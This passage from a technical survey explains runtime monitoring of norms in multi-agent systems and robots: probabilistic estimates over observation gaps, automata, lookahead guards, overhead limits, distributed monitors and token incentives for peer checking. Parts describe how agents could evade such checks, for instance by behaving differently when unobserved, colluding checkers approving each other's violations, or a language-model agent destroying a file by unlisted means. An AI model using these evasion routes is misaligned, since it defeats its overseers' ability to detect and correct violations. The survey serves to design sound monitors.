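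Stoller and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover, which must carry out each command successfully. In their small example model, 93% of dispatched commands lead to a report, and 97% of the reports announce success. Suppose the record shows a command and its dispatch, then a gap of one event. The probability that the command has succeeded is 0.93 × 0.97, or about 90%. If the next recorded event is a new command, the missing event must have been a report, and the probability rises to 97%. If it is another dispatch, the missing event cannot have been a report, and the probability that the command had succeeded by then falls to zero. This monitor gives an estimate during the gap and revises it after the next recorded event, whereas a sound monitor would return "unknown" during the gap.

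### Testing the estimates

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on a software model of a rover mission, using 200 simulated records of 200 commands each. About half the records contained violations. They trained a six-state model on half of the records, hid 47% of the events in the other half, and grouped those records by their estimated probability of compliance. In each group, they compared the average estimate with the share that complied. The average difference was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps.

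A small difference shows that the probabilities are well calibrated, so about 70% of the records rated at 70% do comply. But a monitor can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish compliant records from violations. About half of the records complied, so a monitor that gave every record a 50% chance of compliance would also score close to zero. A builder should therefore also measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the probability that triggers an alarm.

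The test was also easier than normal use. The monitor was given the length of each gap and the command each missing event belonged to, an assumption Stoller and colleagues acknowledge is generally unrealistic. The training and test records also came from the same simulator, whereas agents in a real system may change their behaviour after the training period, especially if they learn when they are unobserved. A model trained on fully observed agents could then underestimate how often agents break rules during a gap.

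Collecting complete records for training may also take a lot of resources. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a method for assigning a confidence to a verdict on an unfinished run when the system's model is unknown. The method selects the model under which the observed run is most likely, given a lower limit on the transition probabilities. But it addresses only uncertainty about how the run will continue, and gaps in a monitor's record also leave some past actions unknown.

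*Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) argues that estimates from learned hidden Markov models are not conservative, so the real risk may be higher than the estimate. Such models are guaranteed to match the system only as the amount of data grows without bound. In a Markov decision process, some choices can have no fixed probability, so a monitor can calculate the risk under the worst choices. This suits autonomous agents better when nobody knows how they will choose, although the worst case may be too pessimistic to be useful. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) also notes that the original algorithm becomes slow over long gaps.

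### Noisy observations

All the sound methods above rely on accurate observations, which a faulty sensor does not provide.

Suppose somebody opens the window in 1% of the hours when n3 applies. The sensor signals 95% of these openings, but it sends a false signal in 2% of the other hours. Because openings are rare, a single signal means only a 32% chance that somebody opened the window. If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent, a signal from both raises the probability to about 96%. Hidden Markov models make the same kind of calculation over time, because their event probabilities can include sensor errors.

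*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses such a model to decide when to raise an alarm. The monitor should raise one exactly when the probability that the system is in an unsafe state exceeds a chosen threshold. The paper gives the first method for constructing monitors that provably do this, in the form of finite automata that read the observations one by one. Checking whether a given automaton is correct is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. If the sensor's real false-signal rate is 5% and the model assumes 2%, the monitor will raise alarms at the wrong times.

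*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) reviews other work on incomplete records, including an algorithm for monitors that temporarily lose events. For a given rule, the algorithm determines whether a monitor can still reach sound verdicts after such a loss, and constructs the monitor accordingly. This extends the detectability test from missing sensors to missing messages.

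### Penalties and early warnings

Penalties are better based on sound verdicts than on probability estimates. If the monitor penalised every agent with an estimated 90% chance of having broken a rule, up to one in ten of those agents could be innocent, even if the estimates were perfectly calibrated. The estimates may also depend largely on how other agents behaved in the training records, which the accused agent cannot influence or disprove.

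A discovered violation proves that the agent broke some rule, but does not identify the action it performed. Criado and Such suggest presuming innocence as far as possible, by assuming that the agent broke the least important of the norms it may have violated. They also note that the monitor does not establish responsibility. Robot 2 had no permitted move, so changing the rule or the corridors would make more sense than penalising the robot, unless it had put itself in that position.

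For early warnings, a probability is more useful than a long list of "unknown" verdicts. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and catching a violation in time saves 20. Then inspecting is worthwhile whenever the probability of a violation is above 5%. A penalty needs a much higher threshold. If penalising an innocent agent is 99 times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the probability has to exceed 99%.

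A monitor can use both methods on the same record. It can report the violations it has proved and rank the remaining cases by the estimated probability of a violation, so that inspectors know where to look first. An inspection may then produce the direct evidence that a penalty requires.

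## Limiting the computation each check takes

A monitor has to finish checking one set of events before the next arrives, or it falls behind. The largest numbers in Criado's simulations were 995 norms, 450 facts and 505 actions. Her bound, the number of norms times the number of facts or actions, gives about 500,000 basic operations per time step (995 × 505). At 100 million operations per second, each step would take about 5 milliseconds. Monitoring a system with 100 steps per second would then take about half the processor's time.

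This is a worst case, because it allows for norms whose conditions mention almost every fact. In the simulations, the activation and expiry conditions contained about one fact each. A program that accesses those facts directly needs roughly three lookups per norm, or 3,000 per step.

Criado's bound leaves out the work of updating the record of known facts. The monitor must find which facts an unobserved action could have changed, and comparing every fact with every action takes up to 227,250 comparisons (450 × 505). With only ten norms, this would take far longer than checking them. It is faster to go through the unobserved actions once and delete the facts each could have changed. The simulated actions had about two conditions each, so this takes around 1,000 lookups.

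### Turning a rule about time into an automaton

Criado's conditions each describe a single state. Rules about the order or timing of events are usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "since" to ordinary logic. A program can translate such a rule into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a table giving the next state for each possible event. The monitor stores only the automaton's current state, and each event takes one lookup, however long the record of events is.

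*Adaptive Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2012) uses a four-state automaton to check a rule in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Several threads, which are parts of a program that run in parallel, share some data. A thread may access the protected part of this data only while it holds a lock, except before it first takes the lock, when the data is still being set up. The states are "never locked", "locked", "unlocked" and "violated". Accessing protected data is allowed in the first two states, but in "unlocked" it moves the automaton to "violated".

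A deadline norm works the same way. Suppose the window in the smart home must be shut within three time steps after somebody switches on the air conditioner:

G(switched on → F≤3 window shut)

The automaton has five states: no duty, three steps left, two steps left, one step left, and violated. Here it reads a record of nine steps.

| Step | Air conditioner | Window | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
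| 1 | switched on | open | three steps left |
| 2 | on | open | two steps left |
| 3 | on | shut | no duty (fulfilled) |
| 4 | switched off | shut | no duty |
| 5 | off | open | no duty |
| 6 | switched on | open | three steps left |
| 7 | on | open | two steps left |
| 8 | on | open | one step left |
| 9 | on | open | violated |

If somebody switches the air conditioner off and on again while a duty is pending, the automaton keeps the earlier deadline, because shutting the window once satisfies both duties. (A monitor that counts every missed deadline has to store the later one as well.)

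### What decides the size and memory

For a deadline of d steps, this automaton has d + 2 states. At one step per second, a one-hour deadline needs 3,602 states, but the monitor can store the state as a 12-bit counter instead of using a table.

Small changes in a norm's wording can make the automaton much larger. If a guard must report exactly ten steps after each alarm, the monitor must store which of the last ten steps had an alarm, which allows 1,024 possible patterns. A delay of sixty steps allows more than 10¹⁸ patterns, too many for any table, although sixty bits are enough to store the current one. Checking "within ten steps" takes much less computation than checking "exactly ten steps later", because the monitor only has to track the earliest open deadline.

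Memory also grows with the number of objects a norm covers. If a courier must deliver each parcel within an hour, the monitor needs a separate counter for every parcel out for delivery.

Demir and Ulus (2026), in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, avoid building the full automaton. Their program, LoomRV, handles rules that refer to the past and creates one small node for each part of the formula. For example, "p since q" means that q was true at some point and p has been true at every step after that. The node needs to store only one true-or-false value, which it updates with

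new value = q or (p and old value).

Operators with time limits need more memory. The deadline norm is violated when somebody switched on the air conditioner exactly three steps ago with the window open, and the window has been open ever since. In the record, somebody switches it on with the window open at step 6, so the node marks step 9 as a possible violation. It would erase the mark if the window were shut before then. The node stores these marks as intervals, and the number of intervals depends on the record and the rule's time limits. Demir and Ulus say that the worst case is rare in practice.

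LoomRV also shares nodes between rules. If twenty rules depend on the air conditioner being on while nobody is home, the program checks that condition once per step instead of twenty times. Demir and Ulus report that LoomRV has 2 to 4.5 times the throughput per rule of conventional monitoring, which checks each rule on its own, and 6 to 12 times the throughput when checking many rules together. LoomRV reserves all its working memory before it starts, which helps on small embedded devices, where a monitor must not run out of memory during a task.

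### Preventing violations by looking ahead

The automaton above reports the open window at step 9, after the deadline has passed. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies guards, which prevent violations while the system runs. A guard takes the history so far and returns the next states that it will allow. It should prevent every violation and leave compliant behaviour alone. It should also always allow at least one next state, because otherwise the system halts, or deadlocks.

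One of their examples can be pictured as a robot at a fork between two one-way corridors. The left one leads through two permitted rooms into a forbidden room, with no other way out. The right one leads to a dock where the robot may stay.

A guard that looks three steps ahead finds the forbidden room and blocks the left corridor at the fork. If it looks only two steps ahead, it finds two permitted rooms and lets the robot into the corridor. One step later it finds the forbidden room, but by then there is no move it can allow, and the system deadlocks.

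For a norm that forbids certain states, the guard never has to look more steps ahead than there are states in the system. A path that has avoided the forbidden states for that long must have visited some state twice, so the agents could repeat that loop forever without a violation. More generally, a guard with enough lookahead can perfectly enforce any safety norm, meaning one where every violation happens at a definite point in the run.

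Alechina and colleagues show that a guard can enforce an obligation without a deadline only by blocking some compliant behaviour. Suppose a robot must dock eventually but may wait first. If the guard always allows it to wait, it may never dock. If the guard forces it to dock within 100 steps, it can't dock at step 101, which the norm permits. Adding a deadline turns the obligation into a safety norm, which the guard can enforce without blocking compliant behaviour.

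Looking many steps ahead takes a lot of computation if the guard searches every path at run time. With four possible moves per step, there are about a million paths of ten steps (4¹⁰). Alechina and colleagues give a method that needs less computation at run time, for norms whose violations depend on the current state and a fixed number of following steps. Before the system starts, an algorithm marks every state that violates the norm, then repeatedly marks any state from which every move leads to a marked state. In the corridor example, it marks the forbidden room and both rooms before it. The guard then only has to block moves into marked states, so it looks only one step ahead.

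The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. A model with 1,000 states and four transitions out of each takes about 4 million basic operations, and the algorithm runs only once. But each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 20 facts can produce a million states, and the 450 facts in Criado's largest simulation can produce more than 10¹³⁵. A builder would have to restrict the model to the few facts that matter for the norm, such as the robots' positions.

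Prevention is also easier when an agent can always safely stay in its current state. If the initial state complies, a guard for a norm that forbids certain states can then block each move into one of them. This works for a slow robot on a level floor but not for a car on ice.

The method assumes that the guard can observe the whole past, has a complete model and can block any transition. But a guard cannot stop a battery from failing or a person from stepping into a corridor, so the algorithm should also mark every state from which an unpreventable event could lead to a violation.

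### Checking robots' actions before they start

Many robots run on ROS 2, a common software platform in which programs exchange messages. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extend a monitoring tool to cover the platform's long-running "actions", such as driving to a location. The monitor intercepts each message and waits for a verdict before forwarding it. In their case study, a simulated robot may drive only while its arm is in a safe position, and the monitor rejects new arm movements while the robot is driving.

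A late verdict can change the monitor's options. The monitor can reject a goal before the robot accepts it, but afterwards it has to request cancellation. Blocking a progress message only hides it from the program that requested the action, and the robot keeps moving.

The monitor normally checks a request and its response separately, so an action with a start request, a result request, 100 progress messages and 3 status updates needs 107 verdicts. If each verdict took 5 milliseconds, waiting for them would add about half a second. Paltrinieri and Ferrando found that the added time grew roughly in proportion to the number of actions when the workload was fixed, and that longer actions and more pairs of communicating programs added further overhead. Checks for one goal can also delay another because all messages share one connection, but Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested only goals that ran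 one after another.

The monitor keeps an entry for each accepted goal and deletes it when the result arrives or the goal is cancelled. If a program never requests the result, the entry stays in memory, so a long-running robot also needs a rule for deleting old entries.

Timings for the check alone can be much shorter. *GARV* (2026) measured a monitor that checks high-level robot plans. Over 28 cases, each timed only once, a call took an average of 0.54 milliseconds for the original plans and 0.69 milliseconds for more detailed versions, which averaged 2.86 actions instead of 1.21. Checking these short plans was fast, but the figures exclude refining the plans, constructing the checker and any calls to a language model, so the robot may have to wait much longer for the complete process.

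### Keeping overhead at a target

Another approach is to fix the acceptable slowdown and let the monitor observe as much as it can within that limit. Huang, Seyster and colleagues, in *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, define overhead as

M / R,

where R is the program's normal running time and M is the time that monitoring adds. With an overhead of 10%, a program that normally takes 100 seconds takes 110. A controller measures the overhead as the program runs, switches monitoring off when the overhead gets close to the target, and switches it on again as soon as possible.

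One monitor recorded the range of values taken by each whole-number variable in a program. On a file-compression program, recording every change would have added about 120% to the running time. With a target of 10% added time, the monitor found ranges that were typically at least 90% as wide as the real ones.

A norm monitor should not be expected to reach a 90% detection rate with the same overhead. Missing one value of a variable hardly affects the range, because successive values are often close together, but a monitor that misses a forbidden action may lose the only evidence of it.

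Rare events are particularly easy to miss. Huang and colleagues' simplest controller applied one overhead limit to the whole program. It scored zero for variables updated 10 to 100 times, because these changed during busy periods when monitoring was often off. A second controller, which gave each event source its own share of the overhead, was more accurate for variables with fewer than 100 updates but less accurate for those with more than a million. Serious violations tend to be rare, so the second design is usually better for monitoring norms.

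A monitor can check some norms well without watching continuously. Suppose a robot must never go more than an hour without reporting its position. After each report it observes, the monitor can ignore the robot for half an hour and then watch for the next report. It flags a violation only if it watches for a full hour without seeing one, so it never accuses the robot falsely. It detects every silence longer than 90 minutes but may miss silences of between 60 and 90 minutes. Huang and colleagues use similar reasoning to detect memory that a program has stopped using.

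The controller itself also takes time. With the target set to zero, the range monitor still slowed the program by 4%, and the memory monitor by 1.1%. The overhead of full monitoring is worth measuring before building a controller. In a text-search program that spent most of its time waiting for the disk, the range monitor observed 99.7% of events with an overhead of only 9%.

### Watching the likeliest violations more closely

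Bartocci and colleagues add a measure of risk. For each monitored object, they estimate how many steps remain before a violation, and they give more monitoring to objects that seem close to violating. They also estimate what happened while monitoring was off. These calculations would be too slow at run time, so the program does them in advance and stores between about 12,000 and 33,000 possible results. Each new event then requires only one lookup, with a small approximation error.

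Bartocci and colleagues tested this on the locking rule in a Linux file system. The monitor observed a random share of the program's function calls. In some tests, it also used the processor's debugging hardware to continuously observe one object per thread, either a random one or the one with the highest estimated risk. The researchers then inserted an error and recorded how often the monitor gave the error a probability above 80%.

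| Share of calls observed | No extra observation | Random object | Riskiest object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 57% | 50% |
| 75% | 31% | 69% | 79% |
| 85% | 34% | 72% | 85% |

Most of the improvement comes from observing an object continuously, regardless of how the monitor chooses it. Most threads had only two monitored objects, so a random choice covered the faulty one about half the time. If continuous observation always revealed the error, random choice would detect about 62%, 66% and 67% of errors in the three rows, close to the measured figures. Choosing by risk did better than random choice at 75% and 85% but worse at 50%.

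The test also counted false alarms, defined as objects with an error probability above 80% after a run without errors. With 75% of calls observed, choosing by risk reduced the number from 47 to 17. At 85%, every version produced about 5,500 false alarms, and Bartocci and colleagues had not yet found out why. They write that the extra observation reduced false alarms in all cases, but at 85% the random choice raised them from 5,502 to 5,606. They do not give the total number of objects, which is needed to calculate the false-alarm rate, or say how much the detection increased running time.

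### Periodic checking

A monitor can also ignore individual events and read the state at regular intervals. If each check takes c seconds and the monitor checks every T seconds, it uses a share

c / T

of the processor, however busy the agents are. A check of 5 milliseconds every 10 seconds uses 0.05%. This predictability is useful on an embedded device whose other tasks have strict deadlines.

A monitor that checks every T seconds detects any forbidden state that lasts at least T seconds, with a delay of up to T seconds. If the state lasts L seconds, where L is less than T, and begins at a random moment, the chance of detecting it is L / T. With checks every 10 seconds, the monitor has a 40% chance of detecting a forbidden state that lasts 4 seconds.

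Periodic checks can also detect actions that leave a trace. Raising the thermostat breaks norm n1, and the setting stays high until someone changes it back. Copying a confidential file may leave no visible trace, so the monitor has to observe the copying itself.

A clock that updates too infrequently can make a monitor's workload look smaller than it is. Huang and colleagues' controller used a clock that updated at fixed intervals. At 10 updates per second, most monitoring operations began and ended between two updates and so appeared to take no time, and the overhead exceeded the target. The problem disappeared at 100 updates per second, and faster clocks brought no further benefit.

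### Signs of overload and what to reduce first

Late verdicts are usually the first sign of overload. Suppose 120 events arrive per second, but the monitor can process only 100. The queue grows by 20 events per second, so a buffer for 1,000 events fills in 50 seconds. After that, the monitor loses one event in six, and each event that enters the buffer waits about 10 seconds for its verdict. If the system instead waits for each verdict, as with Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor, the agents slow down.

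Designers can look for some of these problems in advance. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes work by Dust and colleagues, who model robot programs to check how long messages wait for processing and whether buffers overflow.

Lost events should lead to more "unknown" verdicts. If they do not, the monitor may be treating missing messages as proof that nothing happened. The monitor should therefore record when it lost events, and the operator should track the delay, the number of losses and the share of unknown verdicts for each norm.

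Duplicated work is the first thing to cut, because sharing calculations between norms and computing tables in advance loses no verdicts. For norms that need no immediate response, the monitor can log events and check them at night, provided the log is complete. After that, the builder can switch norms about long-lasting states to periodic checks, and then sample frequent minor violations.

Monitors should keep full observation for as long as possible for obligations with deadlines and for rare but serious prohibitions, because a single gap can prevent a verdict. Shortening a guard's lookahead to save time is also risky, since removing even one step can cause a deadlock.

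## Sharing the monitoring among several agents

Even with these savings, one monitor may not be enough. In a large system, a separate component that checks every agent's actions takes a lot of resources to run and may be unable to observe some places where agents act. Several monitors can process their readings in parallel, and if one breaks down, the rest can continue. A builder can separate observing from judging, let local monitors exchange observations, or pay the agents to check one another.

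### Separating observers from monitors

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) summarises a two-layer design that Modgil and colleagues proposed in 2009. In this design, trusted observers send monitor agents the facts mentioned in the norms, and the monitor agents determine whether anyone has violated a norm.

The monitor turns each norm into a transition network with five states: dormant, activated, violated, not violated and expired. Suppose a workshop must repair an aircraft engine within seven days of receiving an order. The network stays dormant until an order arrives, and the monitor then makes a copy for that engine, so one norm can cover many engines at once. The copy moves from activated to not violated, because there is still time. The duty expires when the workshop finishes the repair or the seven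 days run out. The monitor then judges compliance by the state the copy was in just before it expired.

The monitor must check for violations before it checks for expiry, because if the seven days run out without a repair, the workshop violates the norm at the same moment as the norm expires. A monitor that checked for expiry first would move the copy straight from "not violated" to "expired" and report that the workshop had fulfilled its duty. For other norms, the copy can switch back and forth between "violated" and "not violated". A driver who must keep to the left, for example, may violate the norm, comply again and violate it again before the journey ends.

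Each transition lists the facts that trigger it and names the observer trusted to report each fact. The monitor ignores reports about those facts from anyone else. The transition also provides a short explanation of the verdict, such as "no repair by day seven", but not the underlying cause, such as a supplier that had run out of parts.

### Dishonest observers

This design depends on the observers' honesty, so the participants have to agree in advance on what counts as a violation and who reports it. If the workshop's message counts as proof of repair, the workshop can send it without doing the work, but if the customer's confirmation is required, the customer can withhold it and have the workshop penalised unfairly. The two could instead agree that the engine must pass a test at an independent centre, which reports the result. Because both agreed to this, neither can easily dispute the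 verdict later.

The test centre could still lie or make mistakes. The participants can set norms for it and have another observer check it, but this chain has to end with somebody they trust. They could also appoint several observers and go by the majority. If three observers each misreport 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. Taking the majority doesn't help if the observers collude or all rely on the same faulty instrument.

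### Monitors that exchange observations

Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, in *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, do without a centre. Each monitor observes some facts directly, has its own list of norms, and has links to certain other monitors. When it observes that a fact holds, or receives such a report, it sends the information to all its neighbours. Each link adds a delay of one time step. The delay before a monitor learns whether fact p holds is

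- δ(p) = 0 if the monitor observes p itself
- δ(p) = the number of links on the shortest path to a monitor that observes p
- δ(p) = ∞ if no such path exists.

A monitor reports a violation as soon as all the histories consistent with its information violate the norm, the same test Bulling and colleagues use. Testerink and colleagues prove that if a network of M monitors detects a violation at all, it does so within M steps.

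Suppose the smart home has one monitor on the window and another on the air conditioner. Norm n3 forbids opening the window while the air conditioner is on.

| Step | Window monitor | Air-conditioner monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | window shut | air conditioner off |
| 2 | window shut | somebody switches it on |
| 3 | somebody opens the window | air conditioner on |

At step 3, neither monitor can reach a verdict alone. The window monitor then sends one message, "opened at step 3". When the message arrives at step 4, the air-conditioner monitor compares it with its own record and reports a violation.

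Testerink and colleagues give the example of a road with a priority lane, where a vehicle must leave the lane or have a permit before traffic becomes dense. One monitor observes the lane, one the traffic density and one the permits, and they are linked in a line with the density monitor in the middle. If a car without a permit is still in the lane when traffic becomes dense, the density monitor detects the violation one step later. The lane monitor would need two steps, because the permit information has to cross two links. Detection is therefore fastest if each norm is assigned to the monitor with the shortest paths to all the facts needed to check it.

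### Counting the messages

Sharing observations locally does not always take fewer messages than sending them to a central monitor. Suppose the two monitors in the smart home each take a reading every minute, or 1,440 a day. In one day, somebody opens the window six times and switches the air conditioner on or off four times.

| Design | Messages per day |
|---|---|
| Both monitors send every reading to a central monitor | 2,880 |
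| Both send only openings and switches to a central monitor | 10 |
| Window monitor sends openings to the air-conditioner monitor | 6 |
| Air-conditioner monitor sends switches to the window monitor | 4 |

Most of the saving in messages comes from reporting only events, which also works with a central monitor. Checking the norm locally saves a few more because one monitor already has half the information.

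Passing everything to every neighbour can take far more messages than a central design. In a network of 100 monitors with four neighbours each on average, an observation takes 400 messages if every monitor forwards it once to all its neighbours. One observation per monitor then takes 40,000 messages, compared with 100 if each monitor reports directly to a centre. A builder should therefore send each fact only to the monitors whose norms depend on it. Testerink and colleagues leave to future work which messages a given network needs, and note that faster detection may require more communication.

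Local monitors also need computing time. The published algorithm keeps every possible state of the environment for each recent step and checks the norm against every possible history. Each added fact doubles the number of possible states, as it does for a guard, so each monitor should track only the facts in its own norms.

### Lost and late messages

The algorithm assumes that the monitors run in step with one another and that every message arrives on time. Monitors report only facts that are true, so a monitor that receives no message about a fact concludes that it is false. On the priority lane, losing the message "this car has a permit" would lead to a false accusation, and losing "this car is in the lane" would hide a violation. Late messages also cause errors, because the algorithm uses the expected delay to work out when an event happened. If a message arrives one step late, the algorithm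 assigns the event to the wrong step.

Testerink and colleagues offer no defence against this, but a builder can add one. Monitors can timestamp each message and report "no permit" as well as "permit", so that a missing message leaves the fact unknown. A second route also helps. Suppose each link independently loses 1% of messages, including the direct link from the permit monitor to the density monitor. If an extra link lets the permit monitor also send a copy through the lane monitor, both copies are lost only about 0.02% of the time, but the density monitor has to wait one more step for the second copy.

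### Paying agents to check one another

The agents can also do the monitoring themselves if they have a reason to. Alechina and colleagues proposed paying them in tokens in 2016, and the 2018 paper sets out the scheme in more detail. Their example is a website where some posts break the rules, for instance by using copyrighted images. In the simplest version all violations are accidental, and a share b of posts break the rules. A post goes through these steps:

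1. The author gives one token to a randomly chosen agent.
2. The author asks for volunteers to check the post. Agents with fewer than k tokens volunteer, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the checker finds no violation, the post appears on the site.
4. If the checker finds a violation and shows the evidence, the system discards the post. A randomly chosen agent with at least 1/b tokens then pays the checker 1/b tokens.

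If one post in five breaks the rules, the reward is five tokens. A checker earns it about once in every five checks, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. The website's operator pays nothing, and no one has to collect fines, which would be difficult when agents can leave and return under another name.

A random agent pays the reward instead of the author. Since violations are accidental and equally likely for everyone, each agent pays the same on average either way. This also lets an author post with only one token and no reserve in case the post breaks a rule. Because agents pay each other, the total number of tokens stays constant. If the operator collected the fees and paid the rewards, a long run without violations would drain tokens from the agents until many could not afford to post, while a run with many violations would leave them with so many tokens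 that nobody would volunteer.

Alechina and colleagues prove that this scheme has an equilibrium if there are enough agents and they care enough about future posts. There is then a threshold k at which no agent can gain more than a very small amount by behaving differently while the others follow the rule. At least one agent checks each post, so no violation gets through. But a threshold of zero also gives an equilibrium, in which nobody checks anything. The operator can try to avoid this outcome by announcing the intended rule and asking agents to follow it.

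The scheme discourages free-riding. Agents that never check posts risk running out of the tokens they need to post. Volunteering and then skipping the check earns nothing, because only a proven violation brings a reward. New members start with no tokens, so an agent can't spend its tokens, leave and rejoin with a fresh supply.

The proof applies to large systems, so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations to find out how large a system needs to be. They used a threshold of five, an average of two tokens per agent, and a violation rate of 20%. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the theoretical prediction for a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times as great, which they think may be tolerable. The simulated agents followed the threshold rule automatically, so the results show that the token economy is stable but don't show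 whether real agents would choose to follow the rule.

### When agents break rules on purpose

Deliberate violations are harder to prevent. Suppose a compliant post is worth 1 to its author and a violating one is worth κ > 1. Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium then prevents every violation. If checkers caught every violating post, nobody would submit one. Checkers would then have nothing to find and would stop checking, so authors would again gain more by breaking the rules.

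Their solution is to leave some posts unchecked. The system decides whether to check a post only after the author has submitted it, and does so with probability

1 − 1/κ.

If a violating post is worth 2, the system checks half of all posts. A violating post is then worth 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1, the same as a compliant post. Authors have no reason to prefer either, and the designer can aim for a low violation rate β\*, with a reward of 1/β\* tokens for finding a violation. To keep the actual rate β near this target, the system adjusts the probability of a check to

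1 − β\* / (βκ).

With a target violation rate of 5%, if violations rise to 10%, the system checks 75% of posts and a violating post is worth 0.5 on average. If violations fall to 4%, it checks 37.5% and a violating post is worth 1.25 on average. At the target rate, half the violating posts go unchecked, so 2.5% of all submissions are violations that appear on the site.

In theory the designer can make β\* as small as desired, but a smaller β\* makes the rewards for checking rarer but larger. With a target of 0.1%, a checker earns 1,000 tokens once in 1,000 checks on average, and some agent must hold 1,000 tokens to pay the reward. Agents who want to post next week may not be willing to wait that long. The scheme also depends on authors breaking the rules at about the target rate when they are indifferent between breaking and following them.

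Both versions cover only norms that forbid single actions. They also assume that any agent can check any other and that others can verify the evidence of a violation almost instantly. The main model further assumes that a check always finds a violation if there is one.

### Violations that are a matter of judgement

Some norms leave room for disagreement, such as a rule that encyclopedia articles must be balanced. A checker cannot conclusively prove a verdict on such a norm, and nobody can tell directly whether the checker has read the article. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017) have a randomly chosen committee vote on each submission. Each member's pay depends on how their vote compares with the committee's decision, a method called peer prediction. It relies on people usually agreeing when they make an honest effort to judge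 the same article.

If 20% of submissions are unacceptable, a member receives or pays roughly these amounts in tokens:

| Member's vote | Committee accepts | Committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0 | −1 |
| Unacceptable | −1 | +4 |

The author of the submission pays the rewards and receives the penalties. Suppose the committee has ten members, each of whom misjudges one submission in ten. A member who reads the submissions and votes honestly gains about 0.6 tokens per vote. One who always votes "acceptable" without reading loses 0.2 on average, because the committee rejects a fifth of the submissions. One who always votes "unacceptable" roughly breaks even.

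The payments therefore discourage idle voting, but they hardly discourage a member who wants to suppress other people's articles. By the paper's formula, always voting "unacceptable" costs only about 0.00001 tokens per vote in this example. The main safeguard is that one vote seldom changes the result. The scheme is also expensive for authors. A rejected article can cost them up to about 40 tokens, so they have to earn a reserve before submitting anything.

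Honest voting is an equilibrium, but so is everybody always voting "acceptable" or everybody always voting "unacceptable". Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most members want the standards upheld. This is plausible for volunteers on an encyclopedia, but less so for programs built only to collect tokens. An operator could test for the problem by occasionally submitting clearly unacceptable articles.

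Larger committees make fewer mistakes but take more work. Taking part is irrational if the total effort of checking exceeds the value of a submission. With ten members, the effort of each check must therefore be less than a tenth of what a submission is worth to its author. Alechina and colleagues suggest starting with five members and adding another five only if fewer than four of the first five agree. This takes about 5.4 members on average.

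They state that both the ten-member committee and the two-stage version keep each type of error below 0.05%, but this does not match their own assumptions. If each member is wrong 10% of the time, the two-stage version accepts about 0.06% of unacceptable submissions and rejects about 0.17% of acceptable ones. The single committee of ten accepts only about 0.015% of unacceptable submissions but rejects about 0.16% of acceptable ones, because a tie counts as a rejection.

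Unlike the earlier scheme, this one does not need deliberate violations to give the checkers a reason to check, because authors sometimes submit unacceptable work by mistake. Under the paper's conditions, an author does best to submit only work that seems acceptable. These conditions can fail if violations are very profitable. For example, if authors misjudge their own work 10% of the time and the committee is wrong 1% of the time, the scheme works when a violating submission is worth 2 but not when it is worth 10.

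### Collusion among checkers

Agents can also cooperate to get around the rules. One member of a group might submit a violating post so that another can find it and collect the reward. The 2018 scheme prevents any gain from this by choosing the checker and payer at random, which makes the group as likely to pay the reward as to receive it.

A group of agents can also collude by approving each other's violating posts. Alechina and colleagues calculate that if the group has m of the n agents, the chance that a member's post is checked by another member is (m − 1)/n, or about 10% for 100 colluders among 1,000 agents. To counter this, they propose having several agents check each post independently and publishing it only if all of them approve. With three checkers, the chance that all three belong to the group falls to about 0.1%.

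These figures may be too low because the checker comes from the volunteers, not from all agents. Colluders can volunteer every time, while honest agents stop once they have enough tokens. If half the 900 honest agents volunteer, the chance is 18% with one checker and about 0.6% with three. A designer should calculate the risk from the number of volunteers.

Committees that vote are harder for colluders to control. If ten of 500 volunteers are colluding, the chance that a committee of ten includes at least two of them is below 1.5%. Even then, two colluders who want to get an unacceptable article accepted need at least four of the other eight members to misjudge it. If each of those eight is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

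Dishonest agents may also target the token accounts. If the agents run the scheme without a central operator, each can keep a copy of the accounts and compare it with the others' copies. In the basic version, the system stops if any two copies disagree, so no agent gains by lying, but a single saboteur can shut the system down. Established methods for reaching agreement despite dishonest participants solve this problem if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious. If messages carry secure digital signatures, these methods work with any number of malicious agents.

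These defences all work best in large groups. In a household with five robots, two that collude would check each other's work 20% of the time under the 2018 formula, and five robots would be too few to support a stable token economy. An independent observer would be a better choice there.

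## Checking agents built on language models

The monitors described so far need norms in a formal notation and a list of everything the agents can do. Many newer agents have neither. They choose each step with a language model, a program trained to produce text, and act through tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a program that runs code. Their owners usually write the norms in ordinary language.

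If the owner of the smart home tells such an agent not to waste electricity, the norm specifies no target action for a sensor to register, and the agent may waste electricity in ways nobody has listed. Even a precise norm, such as a ban on destroying a file, is hard to check when the set of possible actions is open. An agent that can run code can destroy the file with a delete command, with a short program, or by overwriting the contents. Criado's monitor infers compliance when its sensors register no target action, and this inference fails if the list of relevant actions is incomplete.

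A language-model judge, a second model that takes the norm and the agent's action as input and outputs a verdict, can handle both problems. But every check requires a model call, which costs money and often takes several seconds, while a simple rule runs in milliseconds.

### Hand-written rules

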